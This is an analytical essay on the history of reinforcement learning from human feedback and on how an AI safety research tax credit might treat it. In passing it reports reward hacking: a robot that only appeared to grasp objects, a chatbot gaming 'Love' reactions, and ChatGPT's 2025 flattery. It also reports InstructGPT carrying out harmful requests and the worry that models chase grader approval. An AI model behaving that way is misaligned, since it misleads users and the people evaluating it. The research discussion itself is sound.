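The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They measured each model by how often raters preferred its summary to the one the post's author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time after training with human feedback, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. After the team adjusted for length, a feedback-trained model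 with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time.

They also measured the effects of over-optimisation, which is training too hard against an imperfect reward model. They trained a series of models, each with a weaker penalty for moving away from its starting point, so that each could move further to get a higher score. At first the summaries improved. Then raters began to like them less, even as the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

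This work was expensive by the standards of the day. Labelers worked for thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to pay people to write an equivalent quantity of high-quality summaries, so they never made the important comparison with a model trained to imitate such summaries on the same budget.

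### InstructGPT

The models in these experiments each did one job, but Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and the researchers took most of their prompts from customers who had tried an early version of the new model on the company's website. Customers asked for help with writing far more often than they asked the kind of question found in standard tests. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. OpenAI called the finished models InstructGPT.

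The researchers trained InstructGPT in three sizes. Raters preferred answers from the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The researchers also compared it with cheaper ways of getting GPT-3 to follow instructions:

| Alternative to InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
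| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on the contractors' demonstrations only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters to check whether InstructGPT had simply learned the tastes of the first group, who worked for OpenAI and had passed a screening test. The second group had taken no test and produced no training data, but they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

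The extra training took far less computation than building the original model. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work done by a machine that performs a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60, or about 1.6% as much, not counting the contractors' time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was at that point a better investment than building a larger model.

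The effects on safety were mixed. On tasks that involved working from a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no less otherwise, and it was no less biased. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because it was better at following instructions. The researchers, who had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, described this tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

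Training on human feedback also made the models worse at some tasks, including certain reading tests and translation from French. Performance lost in making a model better aligned is called an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning. The model then did better than GPT-3 on one test but remained behind on translation and two other tests.

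The researchers acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of specific groups of people. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, the first of whom were picked from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

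### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) says it used the same methods as for InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI added these to the InstructGPT demonstrations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from conversations they had with the chatbot. The underlying model came from the newer GPT-3.5 series.

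Some problems from the earlier research persisted in commercial chatbots. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and attributed this to over-optimisation and to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough. Stiennon and colleagues had found much the same bias two years earlier.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to be so popular. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees started a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

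A few months later, MIT Technology Review asked some of ChatGPT's builders why it had done so well (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 experiments and now led OpenAI's alignment team, said that they did not know. He said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models that software developers had been able to use for almost a year, but it was better aligned with what people wanted. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, agreed that standard tests showed little difference in raw ability, and thought ChatGPT was more accessible and easier to use. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, stressed the conversational data.

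### How much of the success was due to RLHF?

Everyone in those interviews had worked on the product, and their explanations are hard to separate. Human feedback made the model more helpful, but OpenAI had also given it a simple chat window and made it free. In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued in public about how much each change had mattered. Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, had run OpenAI's work on human feedback before leaving in 2021. Habryka runs an online forum where people discuss risks from AI.

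Some people concerned about AI risk thought that RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development. Christiano, defending his decision to work on RLHF, replied that it had not yet mattered much commercially. He argued that developers could get nearly as far with imitation and various cruder fixes, and that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

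Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

The closest thing to a direct test was a pair of models that OpenAI had offered to software developers. The company trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons suggesting that the newer model was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded less because of reinforcement learning than because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that had not noticed how good language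 models had become. He expected that a ChatGPT trained by imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Comparing the two models is a poor test, for reasons that other participants raised. OpenAI may have built them on different underlying data. Both models also depended on human feedback, because text-davinci-002 learned not only from human-written answers but also by imitating the model-written answers that human reviewers had rated most highly. A small gap between the models would therefore suggest that reinforcement learning added little beyond imitating highly rated answers, but it would not show that ChatGPT could have done without human ratings.

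The InstructGPT results favour Habryka's view somewhat more. Raters preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained on demonstrations alone 73% of the time, which is hard to call nearly a tie. But that model had also learned from rankings on another 33,000 prompts, and nobody tested it against a model trained by spending the same effort on more demonstrations, a comparison Stiennon and colleagues had been unable to afford.

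Microsoft then released its own chatbot in the Bing search engine, and it soon became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka thought this supported his case, because if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one well-informed commentator guessed, then RLHF determined whether a company could sell its chatbot. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since the Bing chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Habryka accepted this was plausible and offered to bet on it.

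A company with a reputation to protect may care less about the quality of a chatbot's typical answer than about how bad its worst answer is, especially when users are trying to provoke a bad one. Average ratings can hide such failures, because two models could look almost equal in side-by-side comparisons and still differ greatly in how often they give answers that embarrass the company.

#### The $10 billion and the few days

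The two men disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Christiano initially objected that if ChatGPT alone was worth $10 billion, the effects of all important products and decisions, valued the same way, would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He later withdrew part of this objection because independent effects combine by adding their squares. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each be responsible for a $10 billion swing (100 × 10² = 100²).

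Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google. $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that total, and Christiano said he could probably accept that ChatGPT as a whole had an effect of that size. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be $5 billion or more, but Christiano never accepted that share.

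They also tried to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. Christiano thought it would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building highly capable systems than most AI investment did, and he worried about Google and Microsoft racing each other.

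Christiano's estimate for his own work, which he called a wild guess, was smaller still. He thought his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on early language models as well as RLHF, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what would have happened without the safety researchers. Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF, and named Schulman as a likely candidate. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation. He wanted an example from a laboratory with no connection to Christiano's circle. The only laboratory besides OpenAI that he knew had built its own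 RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Neither man had evidence that could settle this. OpenAI never released a version of ChatGPT with the same chat window but no reinforcement learning, so every estimate of what RLHF was worth to the company depends on a judgement about a hypothetical product. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that human ratings made language models much more pleasant to use, at a small fraction of the cost of building them. OpenAI's researchers knew this months before ChatGPT came out.

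### What developers have changed since

Developers still train on preferences but have replaced several parts of the method, including, in some cases, the human raters. In late 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a language model compares two answers against a written list of principles and chooses the less harmful one, while people still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. Using a model for this is much cheaper than paying contractors and spares them from reading a great deal of unpleasant text, but the resulting model depends on another model's judgement.

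Others have removed the reward model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which follows from a result that Ziegler and colleagues had used four years earlier. For a given reward and penalty, the best possible language model gives each answer a probability proportional to *π*₀(A) × e^(*r*(A)/*β*). Rearranging this expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

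*r*(A) = *β* log [*π*(A) / *π*₀(A)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Putting this into the preference formula gives:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* = *β* log [*π*(A) / *π*₀(A)] − *β* log [*π*(B) / *π*₀(B)]

A developer can now train the language model directly on the comparisons, by making the choices people made as probable as possible. This method uses the same human judgements as before but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

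For mathematics and programming, developers often need no opinions at all, because a program can check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek relied heavily on such checks to train its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025. DeepSeek still used reward models based on human preferences for more general requests, where there is no correct answer to check.

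Training on human approval remains risky. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it excessively flattering. The company had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and it concluded that this had probably contributed to the problem. Users seem to have rewarded compliments, much as Ziegler's labelers had rewarded copying because it was easy to check.

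A more serious worry is that a model might learn to pursue approval for its own sake. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not users or developers want it. As long as the grader favors what they want, a model that tries to please the grader looks the same as one that tries to help. Replacing human raters with automatic checks would not necessarily prevent this, since a model could also learn to pursue high scores from a program.

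## Human feedback research under a purpose-based definition

A purpose-based credit would cover work on human feedback only if the claimant did it to reduce the risk of serious harm from an AI system. Four hypothetical claims show how eligibility would have changed as the method moved from research into products, had the credit existed since 2017. They cover the 2017 experiments with robots and video games, OpenAI's language model research of 2019 and 2020, InstructGPT in 2022, and a present-day product team.

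*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more of the "Love" reactions that users can leave on its messages. The researchers randomly assigned users to a baseline model or to one of two versions that gave these reactions more weight in training. The moderate version raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%. The aggressive version raised it by 28% but also showed reward hacking, meaning it found ways to score well that its makers did not intend. The hypothetical claim assumes that a company's product team did similar work to make its chatbot more popular.

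The exercise leaves out some practical obstacles. In 2017, OpenAI was a tax-exempt nonprofit and DeepMind was based in London. The US research credit excludes work done abroad.

| Claim | Declared purpose | Dominant purpose | But-for test | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, robots and games | Passes, if blog posts count | Passes | Passes, if the test asks about that year | Fails at the time, disputed since |
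| 2019–20, fiction and summaries | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Fails at the time, disputed since |
| 2022, InstructGPT | Passes | Narrowly passes | Probably fails | Mixed |
| Present day, product team | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### What the researchers declared

An examiner who read only the 2017 paper might well reject the claim. Christiano and colleagues began with the problem of getting AI systems to "interact usefully with real-world environments". They required a method that would work for tasks people can recognise but not demonstrate, let non-experts teach the system, scale to large problems and need little feedback. Safety is not among these requirements, and in the conclusion they present the work as a step towards practical applications. They do cite concerns about misalignment in the introduction. A robot trained to clean a table might satisfy a simple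 scoring formula without doing what anyone wanted, and the researchers thought that communicating people's real objectives would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

Both laboratories described the same experiments differently on their websites. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), called the method "one step towards building safe AI systems" and the project "representative of the work done by OpenAI's safety team". *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presented the project as the first result of DeepMind's collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety. The claim qualifies on the basis of these posts, so a statute that relied on declared purpose would have to specify which documents count.

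In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that applying human feedback methods to language was important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, training by imitation cannot correct some of the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own. On the safety side, several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend on people and models communicating in ordinary language. In one of these, called debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge.

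They also described their motivation in two ways. In the paper, they pointed to language tasks that lacked enough training data or a good automatic score. In the accompanying post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they said they wanted to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues described their methods as "motivated in part" by longer-term concerns about misalignment. Near the end of the paper, they described the research as "primarily motivated" by the benefits of aligning algorithms with their designer's preferences. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* placed the project within the company's safety work but gave a short-term aim of better performance on useful tasks. If the law requires only that a claimant declare a safety aim, the 2019–20 claim easily qualifies.

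InstructGPT is the clearest example of research that meets the definition. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's Alignment team, described the project as part of a broader programme to align AI with human intentions. They said they wanted methods that would also work for future systems, which connects improving a writing assistant to reducing the risk of serious harm. The product team doesn't meet the definition because its declared purpose is to get more Love reactions.

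### Which aim was dominant

In 2017 neither laboratory was selling a product that depended on the paper's demonstration of a one-legged robot doing backflips. Safety teams did the work, and the paper's emphasis on cost is compatible with a safety aim. Christiano later recalled that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with it. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start on those problems. His four requirements roughly fit that plan. However, he gave this account years later while defending the work against critics, so an examiner should give more weight to the posts from 2017.

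The 2019–20 claim is harder to decide. Cheerful fiction and summaries of Reddit posts were not really products, and several of the researchers had longer-term safety plans that built on the method. But Christiano says that the team improved the summarisation work until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Safety was probably still the main aim over the two years as a whole, though the evidence for this is weaker towards the end.

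There is substantial evidence that InstructGPT had a commercial purpose. Most of the prompts came from customers, and the main test was how much raters liked the answers to customers' prompts. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for software developers. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

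On the other side, the researchers published the method in enough detail for competitors to copy, which would be an odd choice if they mainly wanted a commercial advantage. They also examined at length whose preferences the model had learned and whether those were the right people to ask, though few customers were paying them to answer these questions. The claim passes narrowly, and another examiner could reasonably reject the whole amount.

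The product team has no competing aim to weigh against popularity.

### Would they have done it anyway?

If Christiano is right that someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, the 2017 claim depends on timing. It passes if the laboratories only have to show that they would not have done the work that year without a safety aim, but it may fail if they have to show that they would never have done it. The first test is better because a research subsidy often pays for getting results sooner, but a statute would have to specify that test.

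The 2019–20 claim probably passes because the first summariser did worse than simple copying. A manager interested only in sales would have had little reason to pay for thousands more hours of labelling. The argument is weaker for the end of 2020, when the summaries were much better.

By 2022, a company with no interest in safety would probably have paid for human feedback training for commercial reasons alone. Customers had been using early InstructGPT models for more than a year, and the extra training was cheap. Raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, and a smaller model costs much less to run.

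This result depends on how narrowly the examiner defines "the work". Other researchers were already training models to follow instructions on public collections of language tasks, so OpenAI would surely have built some instruction-following model without a safety aim. Whether it would have used reinforcement learning from human rankings is less certain. A claimant would describe the project as narrowly as possible, because the more specific the method, the easier it is to argue that nobody else would have chosen it.

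An agency could decide this once for each field instead of for every project. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted the published work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into categories and considered what incentive companies had to pursue each one. Their human feedback category covers better methods for when people struggle to judge a model's output. Users can easily tell whether they like a message, so this category would exclude the product team's work.

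### Did it make anyone safer?

The 2017 agents played games and moved simulated robots, so they could hardly have made anyone safer at the time. But the experiments produced useful knowledge about how the method fails. OpenAI reported that a robot trained to grasp objects had instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The 2019–20 research added the findings on over-optimisation. Both claims pass if knowledge counts as an effect. If only a reduction in harm counts, the answer depends on RLHF's later effects, which people concerned about AI risk still dispute.

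OpenAI released InstructGPT to real users. The model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test designed to elicit common falsehoods, but OpenAI acknowledged that training models to follow instructions might make them easier to misuse. An examiner would have to weigh fewer invented facts against a possible increase in misuse, and the experiments don't measure the two in a common unit.

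The product team measured Love reactions, which do not indicate safety. In the 2025 experiment, these reactions increased most in conversations such as role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Stiennon and colleagues had warned five years earlier that someone could use human feedback to make people dependent on the technology. The increase does not prove that this happened, but it does not support a safety claim by the company either.

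### The same work for a different reason

Ouyang and colleagues anticipated the comparison with product teams. They acknowledged in a footnote that companies commonly train models on human data before releasing them. They wrote that the purpose of that work is to get "a model that performs well on a company's specific use case", whereas their own purpose was "advancing the alignment of general-purpose ML models". Although they had no tax reason to do so, they were in effect using a purpose-based definition.

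Suppose two teams at one company each spend $4 million collecting human comparisons of model outputs, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning. One team wants to find out whether the training teaches models to mislead the people rating them, while the other wants to attract more subscribers. Their code and invoices may be almost identical, but a purpose-based credit of 25% would give the company $1 million for the first project and nothing for the second. This makes sense if the company would have paid for the second project anyway.

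The distinction is fragile, though, because part of the evidence for InstructGPT's safety aim is that the Alignment team built it. A company could move its subscriber project under the head of alignment without changing anybody's work, and a later examiner would see the same evidence of a safety aim. The two teams might also share a reward model, in which case someone would have to divide its cost between them.

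### When a safety method sells

Researchers developed RLHF with a sincere safety aim, but it became part of a product that set off a commercial race. If the critics who think RLHF did more harm than good are right, a safety credit would have helped fund work that increased the risk the credit was meant to reduce. An examiner in 2018 could not have prevented this, because the evidence at the time would have shown a safety team working on a safety problem.

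Christiano replied that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to accelerate it, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should usually be small. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people would resent taxes more. He accepted that particular projects could be exceptions to the first point, and RLHF may be one. Even so, his argument gives a government some reason to judge a credit by all the projects it supports rather than by the most commercially successful one.

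The InstructGPT researchers also had a safety reason for wanting their method to be commercially attractive. If aligning a model makes it worse at useful tasks, companies will be tempted to use unaligned models instead. Ouyang and colleagues therefore looked for a method with a low alignment tax. A team interested only in revenue would have wanted the same thing, so the design is weak evidence of which aim the researchers had.

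Choices where safety and usefulness conflict are better evidence of purpose. OpenAI let InstructGPT carry out harmful requests. The InstructGPT paper explains that training a model to refuse is difficult because the same output can be harmful in one setting and useful in another, and it leaves refusals to later work. This decision counts against the claim that the research was done for safety. A version trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic of the models tested, but raters liked it least. Its answers may have been too short or broken to offend anyone, so rejecting it does not show indifference to safety.

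A strict but-for test could also reward the wrong research. Suppose two methods each halve a chatbot's dangerous answers, but the first leaves its performance intact and the second makes it noticeably worse. A company would adopt the first for its own benefit, so only the second would qualify for the credit. Researchers rarely know at the outset which kind they will find, so an examiner should consider what the company expected when it approved the project, not how attractive the finished method turned out to be.

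### Writing the right aim into the file

The researchers wrote their statements of purpose without a safety credit in mind, so those statements are better evidence than similar ones would be once a credit existed. But the researchers had other reasons to stress safety. OpenAI's posts about the 2017, 2020 and 2022 projects all invited readers to apply for jobs, and the likely applicants included people worried about AI risk.

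Under a credit, the product team could truthfully rewrite its project plan to describe the work as "alignment with users' expressed preferences", and that phrase alone could be enough to pass a test of declared purpose. Stiennon and colleagues described their main aim as aligning algorithms with the designer's preferences, and a chatbot that gets more Love reactions does more of what its designer prefers.

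Christiano's standard is stricter. Although he defends his early work on RLHF, he does not think that improving or studying the method is automatically alignment research. He wants researchers to justify such work by arguing that it helps address important failures. He was especially interested in training models to answer correctly when people cannot easily check the answers, and in cases where a model appears to have information that its answers leave out. He also favored creating small examples of dangerous behaviour in the laboratory to study.

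A tax authority could adopt this standard by requiring claimants to name the failure before work begins and explain how the project might fix it. The 2017 researchers could have named badly specified goals. The InstructGPT team could have named the model's tendency to invent facts, but would have found it harder to explain how making a model more obedient reduces the risk of serious harm. The product team would have to name an important failure that Love reactions measure, and low popularity would not qualify.

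Companies can hire people to write persuasive arguments, and a tax examiner may not recognise a bad one. The examiner can also check which measurement the team used to choose between versions of its model. A company can state any aim in a project plan, but it needs a real measure to decide what to release. If that measure was the Love rate, the examiner has good evidence of what the project was for.

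### Should a company repay the credit if the work makes money?

Suppose a company spends $10 million on honest safety research and receives a $2.5 million credit, which it must repay if the method later becomes profitable. The best argument for this rule is that the company would apply the but-for test to itself. If it sees a 60% chance of profit, the credit is worth only $1 million to it on average, compared with $2.25 million if it sees a 10% chance. The subsidy would then go mostly to research with little commercial value, and nobody would have to read internal messages to identify those projects.

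The government would need to charge interest. Without it, even a company certain to repay after five years would gain about $540,000, assuming an interest rate of 5%.

RLHF shows why the rule would be hard to apply. Well-informed people could not agree on how much of ChatGPT's success to attribute to it, and a tax court would need an answer before ordering repayment. The rule would also penalise the wrong companies. Because the 2017 researchers published their method, any competitor could copy it and keep all its profits, while the laboratory that paid to develop it would lose its credit. Researchers would also have a reason to avoid methods that customers might like, which are the ones companies are most likely to adopt.

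The government already taxes any profits the research produces. If the research eventually adds $100 million to the company's profits, tax at 21% brings in $21 million, more than eight times the credit. Recovering credits from honest claimants therefore seems a mistake. Recovery makes sense if messages from the time show that the company invented its safety aim for the tax return, because then the company never qualified.

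A better way to limit the cost is to stop accepting new claims for a method once companies routinely use it in products, unless the claimant names a failure that existing versions do not fix. The 2017 laboratories would keep their credits, and today's product team would get nothing. Someone would still have to choose the cut-off date. January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default, is an obvious choice, but a strict examiner could pick January 2021, when the company first offered customers an early version.

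## Human feedback research under a list of activities

Under a list of activities, an examiner would not need to know why OpenAI trained InstructGPT or why a product team wanted more Love reactions. Both teams used people's judgements to adjust a chatbot, so a list naming that activity would cover both. Whether the work qualified would depend on what the drafters knew when they wrote the list and how they worded it.

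Nobody has written such a list for RLHF, but researchers have published lists of AI safety problems for a decade, and a legislature would probably have started from one of them.

### Three research agendas as lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published a year before the experiments with robots and Atari games, described five research problems about accidents. One was scalable oversight, which means supervising a system when nobody has time to check everything it does. The paper's example was an office-cleaning robot whose owner could judge its work accurately by inspecting the room for hours, but couldn't do so after every practice run. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible.

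"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested "supervised reward learning", which is essentially training a reward model. It cited an earlier study that used human feedback as the reward, and proposed Atari games as a test. Christiano and colleagues did almost exactly this in 2017, so a list of eligible activities copied from the agenda would have covered their work. This shows less foresight than it seems to, because Christiano also helped write the agenda. An official who consulted the researchers Christiano remembers as sceptical might have left the idea out.

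Listing supervised reward learning as an eligible activity would also cover routine product tuning. A company that trains a reward model on its customers' ratings is doing supervised reward learning, whatever its aim. Amodei and colleagues expected the broader approach to be useful for reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety".

If a legislature had copied only the heading, "Scalable oversight," an examiner would have to ask whether a project was trying to solve that problem, because the heading names a problem rather than a method. The product team might fail this test, because Love reactions cost almost nothing to collect.

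Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a revised and longer agenda. No entry mentions RLHF, although customers were already trying early InstructGPT models. Two entries, value learning and proxy gaming, would still cover it. Value learning means building better approximations of what people value, and proxy gaming occurs when a system exploits flaws in a stand-in for the real goal. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss human approval as one such stand-in and recommend regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes. OpenAI's research on over-optimised summaries would easily qualify.

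Neither entry suits a team trying to make a chatbot popular, since the agenda contrasts people's wellbeing with easy measurements such as clicks and watch time. But the agenda also recommends research on "steerable and controllable text generation", which could help chatbots show virtues such as friendliness. A product team could claim for a friendlier chatbot under the plain meaning of that phrase. Because companies choose which entry to claim under, one loosely worded entry can admit work that more careful entries exclude.

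The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds outside research through its Alignment Project. The section of its agenda on *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* has an entry for "Reward Model Training and Red-Teaming". Any company that trains a reward model could claim the credit under that heading. The subproblems listed there are narrower, and include training reward models where human labels are expensive, learning from judges who see only part of an answer, and testing whether researchers can detect a deliberately flawed reward model. Few product teams do this work, but some would qualify under another subproblem, diagnosing reward hacking, because a company whose chatbot had learned to game its Love score would want to find the cause.

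| Agenda | Entry that would cover RLHF | Would the list cover routine product tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Scalable oversight, through supervised reward learning | Yes, if the list names the method |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Value learning and proxy gaming | Yes, through controllable text generation |
| AISI, 2025–26 | Reward model training and red-teaming | Yes under the heading, rarely under the subproblems |

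All three agendas would have covered RLHF, but each would also have made product tuning eligible by at least one route, so the danger with this method was paying for too much.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives two aims: stopping AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, and designing systems that do not attempt such actions. Researchers can propose any project that serves either aim, even if it is not on AISI's list. This works for a funder, which can reject weak proposals. A tax authority has to pay everyone who meets the definition, so in a statute the two aims would become a purpose-based definition, with the listed activities serving only as examples.

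### What the wording costs

Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million a year on human ratings to tune its chatbot and $10 million on research into supervising models whose work people cannot easily check. Both activities involve learning from human feedback. With a 25% credit, the laboratory would receive $17.5 million if the list of eligible activities included "learning from human feedback", but only $2.5 million if it included just the supervision research.

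Suppose also that the credit is responsible for $2.5 million of the supervision research and none of the ratings, which the company needs for its product anyway:

| Invented example, $ millions | Spending that earns the credit | Tax given up | Extra safety research | Public cost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Learning from human feedback" | 70 | 17.5 | 2.5 | $7.00 |
| "Supervising models that people cannot easily check" | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | $1.00 |
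| The same narrow wording, with $6 million relabelled | 16 | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.60 |

The narrow wording gives the laboratory a reason to relabel its rating work as supervision research. If it added some difficult questions to its rating contracts and reported a tenth of the $60 million this way, the public cost would rise to $1.60. Relabelling all of it would raise the cost to $7.00, the same amount the government would pay under the broad wording if every claim were honest.

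The broad wording "learning from human feedback" would have worked well in 2017. Laboratories were not yet using the method to tune commercial chatbots, so almost all spending on it went to research. Companies have since found a commercial use for it, which makes a tax credit with the same wording expensive.

### How a list ages

A list can omit a new method. A list based on the 2016 agenda's five problems would have left out interpretability, which ARI's list names, because the agenda mentions transparency only as a related topic. The agenda also has no entry for abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. Hendrycks and colleagues included one in their own agenda in 2021, after larger versions of GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without specific training.

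A small technical change can also make research ineligible under a list of activities. Direct preference optimisation uses human comparisons but no reinforcement learning, so a list that named "reinforcement learning from human feedback" would arguably exclude it. Suppose a safety team could get the same result for $10 million with reinforcement learning or $8 million with direct preference optimisation. A 25% credit for the listed method would reduce its cost to $7.5 million, so the team would choose the method that is more expensive before tax.

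AISI's agenda includes a less closely related method called consistency training, which trains a model to give logically consistent answers without human labels. Like the $10 million project, it is meant for work that people cannot easily judge, but a list that required human feedback would exclude it.

A list can also keep a method eligible after it has become standard practice. Lambert describes RLHF as a mature core method in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the laboratory in the example doubled its spending on ratings to $120 million and left its supervision research at $10 million, the broad wording would earn it a $32.5 million credit, of which only $2.5 million would be for the research.

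Companies do not always use standard safety methods, which is one argument for keeping those methods on the list. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, established techniques such as fine-tuning and monitoring could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents. But a research credit is a poor way to fix this problem. Most of the money would go to companies that already use these techniques, and a company that skipped a known precaution does not need more research to know what to do.

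Finally, a name can stay on the list while the work it describes changes. In 2017, "human feedback" meant a paid rater comparing two video clips. Lambert notes that companies now also collect preferences from people using their products. A user's "Love" reaction is also human feedback.

AI ratings raise the opposite question, because they do the same job without a person. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a human-rated example costs about $1.30, while an example that AI models both write and rate costs one to two cents. They trained three small open models on each kind of data, with equal budgets. The AI-rated data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human-rated data never caught up on summaries, and on general helpfulness it overtook AI-rated data only at a budget of $13,000, and only for two of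 the three models.

An AI judge scored these results and might favour data from other AI models, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The models tested were also much smaller than commercial ones. Lambert gives a mixed verdict on AI-generated preference data in his course on the subject, and he writes in his textbook that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of it the latest models use.

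At $1.30 each, $60 million buys about 46 million human ratings. The same number of AI ratings would cost $0.5 million to $0.9 million. If the laboratory switched completely, its credit for this work would fall from $15 million to between $0.1 million and $0.2 million, or to nothing if an examiner decided that AI ratings were not human feedback. The laboratory would argue that they qualify because people wrote the principles the AI applies. The credit would not keep human raters employed, because a human rating would still cost about a dollar after the 25% discount.

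### What a list does well

A safety team planning the $10 million project could look up the entry and count on $2.5 million. It would not have to discount that figure for the risk that an examiner would doubt its motives.

Auditors would also have better evidence. When a laboratory buys human ratings, Lambert writes, it agrees on detailed written instructions with a supplier, which then delivers the data in weekly batches. A small contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000. Much of this evidence comes from the supplier, and an auditor can match invoices to deliveries without judging anyone's motives.

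This advantage shrinks as the wording gets narrower. An invoice shows that a laboratory bought ratings, but not whether the raters could easily check the work. An auditor would need help from someone who understood the task to judge that.

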